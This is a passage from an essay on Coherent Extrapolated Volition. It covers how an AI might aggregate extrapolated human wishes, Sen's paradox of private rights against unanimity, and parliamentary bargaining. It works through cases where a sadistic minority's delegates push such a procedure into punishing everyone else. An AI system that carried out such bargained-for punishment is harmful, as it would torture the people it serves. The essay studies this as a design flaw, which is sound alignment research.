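The extrapolation works because Fred already holds the belief that condemns his plan. Suppose instead that he believes people who hurt others deserve to suffer, and Steve really does hurt others. Reducing Fred's hatred might then leave his wish to punish Steve intact. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes a related distinction in experimental economics between punishing people who break social norms and paying to make someone worse off out of plain spite, envy or malice. The second kind of behaviour appears in experiments such as the "Joy of Destruction" game. These experiments test people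 as they are now, so they can't show which of these impulses would survive reflection.

Some people do expect to go on endorsing punishment. In *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (May 2026), a LessWrong contributor used the term "CEV-monsters" for people who would still value others' suffering after extrapolation. A commenter asked whether that included anyone who values justice for its own sake, even when it involves some suffering. The contributor replied that hurting people in proportion to the harm they had done seemed completely fair and that making someone's descendants suffer for one failed test of willpower was clearly monstrous, with a grey area in between. Fred's wish that Steve suffer could survive in that grey area as a moral wish, and Harsanyi's rule might also allow it.

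### Would a cruel ruler turn out kind?

The contributor was answering Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026), Habryka imagines a ruler who has everything he wants, faces no threat to his power, can learn any fact and can make himself wiser. He argues that even someone most people consider evil would probably use that position to fill the world with flourishing people. (LessWrong writers often use "CEV" for one person's extrapolated volition, as Habryka does here.)

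He thinks a lot of apparent cruelty in dictators comes from having to buy off cronies and crush rivals to stay in power, whatever they would personally prefer. He also thinks the climb to the top selects mainly for competence, and that most powerful people have friends, people they love, and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. He doesn't believe all minds become good as they become wiser. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up with quite different values, and allows that humans might diverge radically too.

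Habryka's answer about personal enemies matters most for private domains. If a ruler hated someone called Bob, Habryka says, the ruler could keep Bob on the old Earth and torture him for eternity. Habryka agrees that this would be bad, but he thinks it would outweigh the good elsewhere only if the ruler also created huge numbers of new people to torture, which would take a very unusual mind. He is asking whether a future under such a ruler would be better than an empty one, and a few thousand victims might not change his answer. But a private domain is meant to protect Bob himself, so Bob would still need one even if Habryka is right.

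Several commenters were less hopeful. One argued that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that a religious zealot might still want hell to exist after he stopped believing in God, because hell had become part of his picture of a just world. Habryka replied that someone who knew everything would need a very strong commitment to keep such a view. Another commenter described someone so angry at Bob that no amount of suffering for Bob is enough. This person realises that letting go of the hatred would spare Bob some pain, and so takes care to reflect in a way that preserves the hatred.

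To Habryka this sounded more like a dysfunctional loop than something a person would endorse. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi refuses to count similar preferences, which he calls "spurious", such as those of a neurotic who washes his hands many times a day under a more or less irresistible compulsion. But the hand-washer's compulsion is contrary to what he truly prefers, while someone who is glad to hate Bob has no such conflict for the AI to resolve.

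The reply in May added that the result could depend on the order in which a person changes. In its example, Hitler gains perfect knowledge and complete control over his own mind. If he learned economics, sociology and psychology first, he might discover that the things he blamed on Jews had other causes, and drop his antisemitism. If he gained that control first, he might make his hatred permanent before he learned anything, out of worry that learning would change his values.

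One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2004 paper allows for this. The AI is supposed to consider all possible paths, and a volition that depends on the path has a lot of spread and so gets less weight. That seems a fair reading. But spread would reduce the weight of the kind Hitler as well as the cruel one, so the extrapolation might produce neither repentance nor a firm wish to do harm.

The contributor guessed that 5% to 50% of people would still hurt others for no strategic reason once they felt completely secure. One commenter estimated that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy. Another estimated that under 5% would want large-scale suffering, but thought that rather more might take revenge on particular enemies and otherwise behave well. These are all guesses, but even 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, and one of them could be enough to put Ben in trouble.

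### How far apart people might end up

People might also end up wanting very different things without being cruel. Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), calls robust agreement after reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He draws on Yudkowsky's warning that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values could produce a future with almost nothing of worth in it. Two sets of values can agree in ordinary situations but diverge widely when someone pursues each of them as hard as possible. Carlsmith sees nothing in this argument that limits it to AIs, so he applies it to people.

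Classical utilitarians, for example, want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care above all about reducing suffering. The two groups have a lot in common, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith still thinks that a great many humans would do far better with such power than a paperclip-making AI would, and he doesn't conclude that people are as alien to one another as that AI would be to them.

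Private domains could accommodate some of this divergence. Carlsmith mentions full-scale egoists, who want things only for themselves, as a familiar case of people whose values conflict. A division would suit them almost perfectly, as long as each was content with the size of her share, because none of them would mind what the others did in their own domains. A committed negative utilitarian would be much harder to satisfy, because she would object to even minor suffering in anyone else's domain, however empty her own was.

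### Counting every wish, or choosing which to count

An AI could try to avoid taking sides by counting every wish that survives extrapolation, whatever it is about. In an earlier essay on what it means to help people, Carlsmith imagines sadists scattered across the universe who all want there to be suffering in one patch of desert that they will never see. Anyone suffering there would have a very strong preference against it. But if there are enough sadists with strong enough preferences, the sum favours the suffering, even though none of them will ever find out whether it happened.

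The obvious fix is to exclude the sadists' wishes, as Harsanyi would. Carlsmith asks what justifies the exclusion if the aim was to give people what *they* want. Suppose a crowd wants a desert turned into paperclips and a single conservationist wants it left as sand. Someone who adds up preferences would probably let the crowd have its way. The preferences can be identical in the sadists' case, with many wishes on one side and one strong wish on the other. If we let the crowd have its way about sand but not about suffering, we are relying on our own view that suffering matters more.

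Filtering can also override kind wishes. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. A helper can give them 5 units of pleasure each, or give Sally 9 and Bob none. If the helper ignores Bob's preference about Sally, as Ng recommends, it gives them 5 each, because a total of 10 is more than 9. But both Sally and Bob would rather she had the 9, and would still think so after reflection, so only the helper prefers the even split.

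Carlsmith reluctantly chooses to filter. He thinks that people who help others always act partly on their own idea of what is worth having, and that no higher authority has approved that idea. He would still go a long way toward helping others on their own terms. Filtering is easier to accept from a person than from a superintelligence, because Bob can argue with a friend or turn down a present, but he may have no way to refuse a filter in an AI that runs the world.

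The designers could also filter wishes by whose life they concern, regardless of motive. Cederborg's proposal works roughly this way, by giving each person a say over whether the AI adopts preferences about her. The AI wouldn't need to work out whether Anna objects to Ben's lamps out of principle or spite, but it would need to decide whether the sky over Ben's planet is part of his life or his children's.

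## Why unanimity and private choice can conflict

Suppose the AI knows exactly which matters belong to Anna and which to Ben, and won't let either of them overrule the other on those matters. It still seems that the AI could safely grant a wish about other people's lives if everybody shares it. If Anna, Ben and everyone else would all prefer one outcome to another, refusing doesn't seem to protect anyone.

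Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no procedure can guarantee both private choices and shared wishes. Even if a procedure protects only one choice for each of two people, some preferences will force it to override one of those choices or reject an outcome that everyone prefers. The paper starts from the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. On this view, society should let you have pink walls even if most people would like them white, and let you sleep on your belly even if most people think you should sleep on your back.

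### Three conditions

The theorem concerns rules that take everyone's preferences and choose at least one outcome from those available. An outcome is a complete description of the world, down to the colour of each person's walls. Sen requires such a rule to meet three conditions.

- **Any preferences allowed.** The rule must give an answer however people rank the outcomes, even if their rankings are odd or meddlesome.
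- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the rule never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Economists call this the Pareto principle, hence the "Paretian" in Sen's title.
- **Minimal liberty.** At least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of outcomes. If Anna is decisive over *x* and *y* and prefers *x*, the rule never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever anyone else thinks. If she prefers *y*, it never chooses *x* when *y* is available.

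Minimal liberty is a weak condition, since it can hold even if everyone else on Earth has no protected choices. In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, a collection of earlier papers, the economist Kotaro Suzumura (2007) adds that the two outcomes in a pair should differ only in something personal to the decisive person. Otherwise the condition would have little to do with liberty.

### One book and two readers

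Sen's example involves two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

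What a person reads is his own business, so the rule must follow Prude's preference between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. It must also follow Lewd's preference between reading it himself and nobody reading it.

1. It can't choose "nobody reads", because Lewd would rather read the book and that is his decision.
2. It can't choose "Lewd reads", because both of them would rather Prude read it.
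3. It can't choose "Prude reads", because Prude would rather nobody read it and that is his decision.

Going back to "nobody reads" restarts the cycle. A rule that respects both private choices gives the book to Lewd, although both men prefer to give it to Prude.

The same argument works for any outcomes. Suppose Anna is decisive over *x* and *y*, Ben is decisive over *z* and *w*, and all four outcomes are different. Since the rule must handle any preferences, we can pick awkward ones:

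- Anna ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, from best to worst.
- Ben ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*.
- Everyone else agrees with Anna.

Anna prefers *x* to *y*, so her protected choice rules out *y*. Ben prefers *z* to *w*, so his rules out *w*. Everyone prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, so unanimity rules out *x* and *z*, and no outcome is left. If the two pairs share an outcome, three outcomes are enough to create the conflict, as with the book. If Anna and Ben are decisive over the same pair, they conflict whenever they disagree about it.

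The proof doesn't use how strongly anyone feels. Measuring preferences more accurately therefore wouldn't help an AI keep both guarantees, because each is supposed to hold regardless of how strong the preferences are.

### Letting a right lapse when it would backfire

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a rule that keeps unanimity and allows any preferences, but weakens the guarantee of private choice by letting rights sometimes lapse. A person's right lapses if using it would lead to something he likes no better than what he turned down, because of other people's use of their rights or because of unanimous preferences.

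Suppose Prude uses his right to refuse the book. Nobody is reading it, so Lewd uses his own right to pick it up. Prude likes this less than reading the book himself, so Prude's right lapses. Lewd keeps his right because an unread book is the worst outcome for him. The rule then chooses "Prude reads", which both of them prefer to "Lewd reads". Gibbard proved that a rule of this kind can always give an answer.

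But Prude ends up with a book he doesn't want to read and never agreed to read. He loses his protection because Lewd is entitled to do something Prude would hate even more. If a private domain worked like this, it would protect people least when they minded most about what their neighbours did.

A seemingly small change also makes the rule fail. Gibbard's version suspends a right even when the person would end up as well off as before. Jerry Kelly, another social choice theorist, thought that a right should lapse only if the person would end up worse off. Suzumura proved that, with this change, no rule can honour the remaining rights for every set of preferences, even without the unanimity condition.

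### Taking options off the table

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to treating a right as a weight in society's ranking of outcomes. In his view, people exercise their rights first, and this fixes some features of the world. A social ranking applies only to what remains, "if there are any choices left to make!" If Nozick has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, nobody needs to rank the worlds in which he lives in New York.

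Nozick's approach avoids the contradiction by applying unanimity only to the options that private choices leave open. In Sen's example, Prude refuses the book, which removes "Prude reads", and Lewd decides to read it, which removes "nobody reads". Only "Lewd reads" is left, so there is nothing to rank and no cycle. But Prude and Lewd would both still prefer "Prude reads".

The economist M. J. Farrell made a similar proposal in 1976. He thought a liberal would say that society has no choice to make between two outcomes that differ only in a private matter. Society should choose among groups of such outcomes and leave each person to settle the private details. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) quotes his admission that drawing up these groups would be a major political issue, since some people want to leave much more to individuals than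 others do. An AI using Farrell's method would still need to decide whether Ben's lamps were a private detail.

### Rights as moves in a game

Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura developed Nozick's idea in a 1992 paper. They argue that Sen's decisiveness doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by a right. In an example they borrow from Gibbard, a conformist and a nonconformist each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants them both to wear the same color, and the nonconformist wants them to wear different colors.

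If both wear white, the nonconformist would rather wear blue. If he changes, the conformist would rather wear blue too, and once both wear blue, the nonconformist would rather go back to white. Whatever they wear, one of them would prefer to change his own shirt. If each man's preference about his own shirt always had to prevail, no outcome would be allowed. This contradiction arises without any unanimity requirement. But if each man picks his own shirt, nobody has violated anyone's right to choose.

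The 1992 paper therefore describes rights with a *game form*, which lists the players, the moves open to each and the outcome of every combination of moves. A person with a right may choose any permitted move, and other people must not use forbidden ones, such as demanding a party invitation at gunpoint. The right doesn't guarantee that the person will like the result. Such rights can't contradict one another, because everyone can always make a permitted move.

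Some rights don't depend on the holder's preferences. The paper gives the example of a Hindu who would welcome martyrdom. If the government executed him for being a Hindu, it would violate his right not to be persecuted, even though he wanted to be martyred. Ben's immunity from other people's preferences could work the same way, as a list of things the AI must not do to him on anyone else's behalf.

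Game forms suit private domains well. In their private domains, Anna alone controls the lights on her planet, and Ben alone controls the lights on his. But their choices can still lead to an outcome that neither of them wants.

Suzumura shows this by giving Prude and Lewd each a copy of the book. The example also works with two planets if Ben becomes as meddlesome as Anna. Suppose she thinks everyone should live under a dark sky, he thinks everyone should live under a bright one, and each cares more about the other's sky than about their own.

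| | Anna's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both planets dark | 1 | 4 |
| Anna's bright, Ben's dark | 2 | 2 |
| Anna's dark, Ben's bright | 3 | 3 |
| Both planets bright | 4 | 1 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna is better off by her own ranking if she keeps her planet dark. Whatever Anna does, Ben is better off by his if he lights his planet. So she has a dark sky, he has a bright one, and each gets their third choice. Both would rather that Anna lived under floodlights and Ben in darkness. (This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose what is best for themselves get a result that both like less than another they could have reached.)

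The 1992 paper says this conflict "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights". Gotoh and colleagues report that later work proved that several versions of the conflict arise in game forms. They also quote Sen's 1992 reply, warning against being "too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". Sen thought we still have to ask which moves a society permits and why.

### Making a deal

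Anna and Ben could make a deal in which she lights her planet and he darkens his. Both would then get their second choice instead of their third. In Sen's example, Prude promises to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Nobody overrides anyone's right, because each person gives up a protected choice voluntarily. To allow such deals, we have to let people sign away their private choices.

Sen has replied that such a contract would be hard to enforce without threatening liberty. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it either. He could sit with it open and think about something else, so someone would have to check that he was really reading. Sen thinks policing people's private reading is a strange way to protect a liberal society. A superintelligent AI might easily check whether Prude was paying attention, but that would make the intrusion worse.

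Sen also asks why the two men would sign a contract. Prude may prefer reading the book himself to letting Lewd read it, and still think that Lewd's reading is none of his business. We can't infer from his ranking alone that he would want a contract to control what Lewd reads.

Another suggestion is to trade the rights themselves. Under a scheme by Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan (1987), Prude would decide whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does, and Lewd would decide whether Prude reads it or nobody does. Prude would stop Lewd from reading it, Lewd would make Prude read it, and the cycle would disappear. Suzumura objects that letting one man decide what another reads, according to his own tastes, is paternalism. Such trades can also turn a consistent set of rights into an inconsistent one.

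People who could predict one another well enough might not need a contract. Suppose Anna's policy is to light her planet if and only if Ben darkens his. If Ben can predict this, he has a reason to darken his planet that he wouldn't have if he took her choice as fixed. Suzumura analyses a dilemma like theirs with a branch of game theory in which players choose policies for responding to one another and can predict each other's policies. The exchange that Anna and Ben both prefer can then be stable, as can the ordinary result. The people whom CEV extrapolates might be able to predict each other like this. But there is no stable outcome under this method when one person wants to match and the other wants to differ, as with the conformist and the nonconformist.

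### Preferences people don't want counted

Sen's own solution weakens unanimity. He thinks we should distinguish having a preference from wanting it to count in a social decision. A private choice might be secure only if some preferences don't count, and the people who hold them might agree to this.

In Suzumura's precise version, a *liberal* can keep all her preferences about her own protected matters, but asks for her other preferences to count only where they are compatible with a ranking that respects everyone's preferences about their own protected matters.

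Suppose Lewd is a liberal. He would rather read the book than leave it unread, and Prude would rather leave it unread than read it. A ranking that respects both choices must put "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last. Lewd's wish for Prude to read the book conflicts with this ranking, so he asks only that his wish to read it himself be counted. The two then have no unanimous preference for "Prude reads" that counts, and Lewd reads the book.

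He might still be happier if Prude read it, but he doesn't want society to act on that. Sen proved that one liberal is enough to remove the conflict, provided the protected choices don't already contradict one another, because a preference doesn't count as unanimous if one person withholds it. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, connects the paradox more broadly with what "preference" and "unanimity" mean, and with how people form preferences when their lives affect each other.

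Yudkowsky already asks for something similar in CEV. Before the AI uses one of Fred's desires, it has to establish whether Fred would want that desire to count toward his volition. An extrapolated Anna might still dislike Ben's lamps but want the AI to ignore her dislike when it decides what happens on Ben's planet.

One person like Anna might not be enough, though. CEV doesn't require unanimity, so if nearly everyone else wanted Ben's lamps off, the AI might still switch them off. Enough people would have to withhold such wishes, or oppose acting on them, to stop the wishes from cohering.

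### What an AI could and couldn't guarantee

Sen's theorem is about rules for societies, so applying it to CEV is an inference. Suppose an AI must never choose an outcome when every extrapolated person prefers another available one. Suppose it must also give at least two people a domain in which each person's own extrapolated preference settles the choice between one pair of outcomes. The AI can't guarantee both if it has to handle every possible set of extrapolated preferences.

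A system that follows nearly unanimous wishes has the same problem, because it also follows unanimous ones. It could run into the conflict more often. If one person in eight billion is content with the lights on everyone's planets, the preference for turning them all off is no longer unanimous, but that person might have almost no effect on whether the other wishes cohere.

Allowing for different points of view doesn't solve the problem either. Anna may see Ben's lamps as something he does to his children, while Ben sees them as lighting. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently. Chung proved that individual rights can still conflict with unanimity, although some had hoped that allowing for different perspectives would weaken the paradox.

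None of this shows that the conflict would arise for the preferences people would actually have. In the two-planet example, suppose each person gets *b* units of satisfaction from having their own sky as they like it, and *k* from having the other person's sky as they like it. Each gets *b* if they control their own skies and *k* if they make the exchange, so both prefer the exchange only if *k* is greater than *b* for each of them.

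If Ben doesn't care about Anna's sky, his *k* is zero and he will never prefer the exchange. Anna may still be very unhappy about his lamps, and the division would leave her wish unmet. But no unanimous wish conflicts with letting Ben keep them, so the theorem would not pose a problem for the AI.

Small preferences can add up when there are many people. Imagine a thousand people with a planet each. Each person gains 5 units from lighting her own planet and loses 0.01 for every other planet that is lit. If they all light their planets, each ends up with 5 − 9.99 = −4.99 units. If all the planets are dark, each has zero. So everyone would prefer all the planets dark to all of them lit, even though each person cares 500 times as much about lighting her own planet as about whether any one neighbour lights theirs.

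The choice of what to protect therefore matters. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), by the economist Dennis Mueller, considers rights that everyone in a community agrees to put in a constitution. Such rights can produce a similar paradox, but Mueller argues that conflicts will be unlikely and the losses small if the constitution's writers choose the right actions to protect. Sleeping positions are probably a good candidate, since most people care a lot about their own and hardly at all about anyone else's. Lighting a planet may be a worse candidate if a thousand neighbours can see it.

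Some people would want more than a low chance of conflict. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is unfree if anyone has the power to interfere with her at will, even if nobody ever wants to. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that a version of Sen's paradox applies to this kind of freedom, and that this version is harder to escape by ruling out troublesome preferences. Knowing that everyone else is happy to leave him alone now won't reassure Ben much if he wants his domain to stay safe even if they change their minds.

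People could also agree to have private domains and then all dislike what happens in them. Suzumura constructs a case with two people, one who cares only about outcomes and one who cares most about having a fair procedure. They can each choose their own religion or let society choose one for both. Under either system, each decides whether to read a certain book. Both prefer free choice of religion, one on principle and the other because of what it leads to. But their preferences about the book are like Lewd's and Prude's, so one of them reads it when both would rather the other did.

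If extrapolated humanity unanimously chose private domains, an AI could end up in the same position. Everyone would want Anna and Ben to control their own skies, but everyone might also want each of them to have the other's sky. The AI could respect the agreement about who decides. To give everyone the outcome they prefer instead, it would have to take the switches away from Anna and Ben or get them to agree to a swap.

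## Bargaining between delegates, and the power it gives to those who want to harm others

To agree to a swap, Anna and Ben have to be able to bargain, as the imagined delegates on Arbital do. Each *delegate* perfectly represents one person's extrapolated wishes. The delegates make deals and vote, and the AI does what they decide. This is *parliamentary CEV*, which Cederborg abbreviates to PCEV. It protects minorities better than a plain majority vote, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who sincerely wants other people to suffer.

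### A parliament inside one head

Bargaining between delegates began as advice for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks that theory is to be true. The delegates bargain for each other's support, then vote, and the person acts on the result.

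Suppose someone assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. The egoist delegates win most votes. But the utilitarians can concede every other issue in return for the one they care about most, so the person lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

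In the parliament as described so far, if one theory has 51% of the delegates, they can win every vote and have no reason to bargain with anyone. To fix this, Bostrom added what he called an extra trick. The delegates act as if the result were decided by a lottery, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know that.

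Newberry and Ord (2021) worked this out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 represent a rule against eating pork.

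Without bargaining, the curry might get votes only from the 10 delegates who care about clams. But those 10 strongly object to the linguine, 60 delegates strongly object to the pie, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Since any vote for a dish seems to give it a chance of being served, each group has a reason to persuade the others not to vote for the dish it objects to. Newberry and Ord think Kira would most plausibly end up with the curry.

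### How an imaginary lottery protects minorities

Arbital replaces the moral theories with people. Suppose 51% of delegates want every sky dark and 49% want every sky bright. Each side gets 10 units of utility if it gets its way everywhere, 0 if the other side does, and 8 if they divide the planets between them.

If the delegates know that the most votes will win, the dark side can vote for darkness and get its 10. If they believe the lottery will decide, the dark side expects 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 from refusing to deal, and the bright side expects 4.9. Both would rather have the 8 they get from the division, so all the delegates vote for it and it also wins the real count. Parliamentary CEV could therefore produce private domains even though a narrow majority would have preferred to decide everything.

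A group's bargaining power shrinks with its numbers, but doesn't vanish when it falls below half. If only 10% want bright skies, the side that wants dark skies expects 9 from refusing, so it won't accept a division worth 8. It would still accept one worth more than 9, perhaps one that sets aside a few remote planets where people can light whatever they like.

If Ben is the only person who wants lamps, he has very little to bargain with. He can concentrate all his influence on his own planet, which may be enough if nobody else minds much. Arbital argues that the minority who want animals protected should have to use some of their negotiating strength to get that protection, because building it in from the start could seem unfair to everyone else. By the same reasoning, Ben would have to use some of his influence over the future to be left alone.

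What each side can get depends on the *negotiation baseline*, which is what the parties assume will happen if they don't agree. In this parliament, delegates who can't agree would each vote for their own favourite outcome, and they believe the AI would then draw one vote at random. This would in effect make a randomly chosen person dictator. Newberry and Ord note that their voting rule is mathematically similar to a procedure called Random Dictator. They avoid the name because their delegates bargain first, so the vote drawn may well be for a compromise. But the possibility of a dictator still determines which compromises the delegates will accept.

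Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain why the baseline matters so much. The parties can only consider agreements that leave none of them worse off than the baseline, and a party that gains little from agreeing is in a stronger position. The possible baselines they list include a random dictator, "doing nothing", and a point at which every party gets the worst result available to it.

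### The fanatics and the heretics

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes what happens if a few of the possible dictators are cruel. Cederborg assumes that extrapolation works and that each delegate represents its person perfectly. In his scenario, a small number of fanatics think everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They believe heretics deserve it, much as many people have believed that heretics deserve eternal torment in hell, and are not bluffing to get a better deal.

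Cederborg calls the fanatics' favourite outcome Maximum Punishment, but they would accept a Lesser Punishment if it were much more likely to happen.

1. The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for Maximum Punishment, because they believe that even a few votes give it some chance of winning.
2. The heretics' delegates believe in the lottery too, so they think there is a real chance of Maximum Punishment.
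3. The fanatics' delegates offer to vote for Lesser Punishment instead, provided that most of the heretics' delegates do the same.
4. The heretics' delegates compare a small chance of Maximum Punishment with a near-certainty of Lesser Punishment. If the small chance is worse, they accept, because that is the best they can do for the people they represent.
5. Lesser Punishment gets the most votes, and the AI carries it out.

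Suppose the fanatics are 1% of humanity, and the heretics value living in peace at 1, Lesser Punishment at −50 and Maximum Punishment at −10,000. If the heretics' delegates refuse the deal, their expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −99.01. Accepting it gives them −50, so they vote for Lesser Punishment for the people they represent.

The heretics' delegates accept a punishment to avoid the risk of losing a lottery that will never take place. If they had all voted for peace, peace would have won by 99% to 1%. Their false belief in the lottery gives the fanatics their power, but it also protects minorities. As Cederborg points out, if the designers told the delegates the truth, any majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

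In this example, the heretics would accept any Lesser Punishment better than −99.01, which is about a hundredth as bad as Maximum Punishment. If the AI could devise a Maximum Punishment ten times worse, they would accept a Lesser Punishment about ten times worse. So the only limit on Lesser Punishment is that a clever AI must be able to devise something far worse.

In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> new minds for every heretic, designed so that this heretic will care about them as much as possible. It then subjects these minds to the most horrific treatment that the heretic can comprehend, for 10<sup>15</sup> subjective years. If Maximum Punishment is sufficiently worse than this outcome, the difference between this outcome and the heretics' favourite one is small compared with the gap to Maximum Punishment, and the negotiation treats the heretics as nearly indifferent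 between the two.

This is surprising because Newberry and Ord recommend the parliament partly as a defence against fanaticism. A moral theory's power comes from its number of delegates, so it can't gain more by rating everything as enormously important. But Cederborg's fanatics get their power from how much everyone else wants to avoid being tortured, not from how much they themselves care. Newberry and Ord also count it as an advantage that delegates will make concessions until the lottery contains no vote that they would badly want to avoid. If some delegates would vote for hell, this incentive pushes the delegates who fear it to make concessions to them.

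(Cederborg has the delegates vote only once, on what successor AI to build. A parliament that holds many separate votes can contradict itself, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Newberry and Ord show that putting everything into one enormous decision avoids this, though the decision may be too complicated for a human to work out. A superintelligence might manage it.)

### How few people it takes

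Yudkowsky accepted the argument and added a simpler version to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone but themselves. For the others, hell is worth −100, heaven is worth +1, and nothing at all is worth 0. If there is no deal, they expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

Going without a deal is slightly worse for them than getting nothing, so they would rather give the hostile 1% the entire future than have no deal.

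We can work out how many hostile people this takes. Let *p* be their share of the population and let hell be *h* times as bad as heaven is good. With no deal, everyone else expects

(1 − *p*) − *ph* = 1 − *p*(1 + *h*).

This falls below zero when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *h*). With Yudkowsky's numbers, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99%, so his 1% is only just enough. The number of people needed falls quickly as hell gets worse.

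| How many times worse hell is than heaven is good | Hostile share needed | Out of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion |
| 10 | 9.1% | 730 million |
| 100 | 0.99% | 79 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

Yudkowsky uses the term "negative skew" to mean that someone who wants to hurt you can do far more harm with a given amount of resources than a friend could do good. This seems likely to hold for people as they are now, since most of us would turn down a day of the best experience possible if it came with a day of the worst.

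The calculation also assumes that everyone who isn't hostile wants the same heaven. If the AI drew Anna's vote and darkened Ben's planet, Ben would get less than 1. That would lower his expectation without a deal, so even fewer hostile people could push it below zero.

A hostile group below the threshold still has a lot of bargaining power. Suppose it makes up half a percent of the population and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good (*h* = 100). Without a deal, everyone else faces a lottery with an expected value of 0.495, where heaven is worth 1, so they would give up about half the future to avoid it. An ordinary minority of the same size could ask for about half a percent. In general, a hostile group can extract at most 1 + *h* times what an ordinary group of its size could.

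This is the worst deal the others would accept, though, and they might get a better one. The fanatics also want a deal, since otherwise they have a 99% chance of watching heretics live happily. How the two sides would share the gains depends on the details of the bargaining, which Newberry and Ord don't fully formalize.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a standard formula, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. For each possible agreement, it raises each party's gain over the baseline to the power of that party's weight and multiplies the results. It then picks the agreement with the largest product. They apply it to moral theories, but we can try it on Yudkowsky's example.

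Suppose the hostile 1% assign a value of 2 to hell for the others, 1 to having all the resources, and 0 to the others' heaven. Without a deal, their expected value is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If a deal lets the others keep a fraction *s* of the resources, the others gain *s* + 0.01 compared with no deal, and the hostile group gains 1 − *s* − 0.02. These gains always add up to 0.99. The formula gives the others 99% of that total, so *s* is about 0.97.

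So the hostile group gets about 3% of the future rather than all of it, which is still three times what an ordinary 1% would get. If hell is 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the hostile group gets everything under the same formula. Yudkowsky's threshold may overstate what a hostile 1% would win when hell is only 100 times as bad, but a superintelligence could probably devise a much worse hell.

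### Do the numbers have to be so large?

One reader replied to Cederborg that human preferences are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how bad anything can be for a person. If 10<sup>15</sup> years of horror is close to that limit, Maximum Punishment can't be much worse. The heretics would have no reason to accept the lesser punishment for certain to avoid a small chance of the greater one. The reader compared the case to Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets money from you by claiming, very implausibly, to control an astronomically large reward or punishment.

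Cederborg agreed that the heretics would refuse if both punishments were about equally bad for them, but he doubted that the punishments would be that close. The lesser punishment includes only horrors that its victim can comprehend, while Maximum Punishment has no such limit. He also thought that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, was too large to count as Pascal's mugging.

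Bounded preferences help only up to a point. If nothing can be worse than −100 and 1% of people are fanatics, the heretics will accept nothing worse than −0.01, so they won't agree to be tortured. They might still agree to give up everything they wanted from the future, because Yudkowsky's example already has a lower limit of −100. To take away most of the fanatics' power, the limit would have to be close in size to the value of heaven. Another reader suggested that future minds might be built so that their best experiences were about as intense as their worst. If the delegates weighed outcomes in the same way, *h* would be close to 1, and the fanatics would need half the population.

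The argument doesn't depend on torture or large populations either. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested a version with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Suppose the other four value cake at 1 and a hard spanking at −10. If they refuse to deal, they face an 80% chance of cake and a 20% chance of a hard spanking, with an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. A light spanking without cake is worth −1 to them, so all four vote for that instead, even though they could easily outvote the sadist. The sadist agrees if a light spanking is at least a fifth as enjoyable to watch as a hard one.

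### Would anyone still want this after reflection?

Extrapolation might remove the hatred before the delegates meet, as it does for Fred in Yudkowsky's example. One reader guessed that nobody's extrapolated volition would include eternal torture, because people who advocate it are confused.

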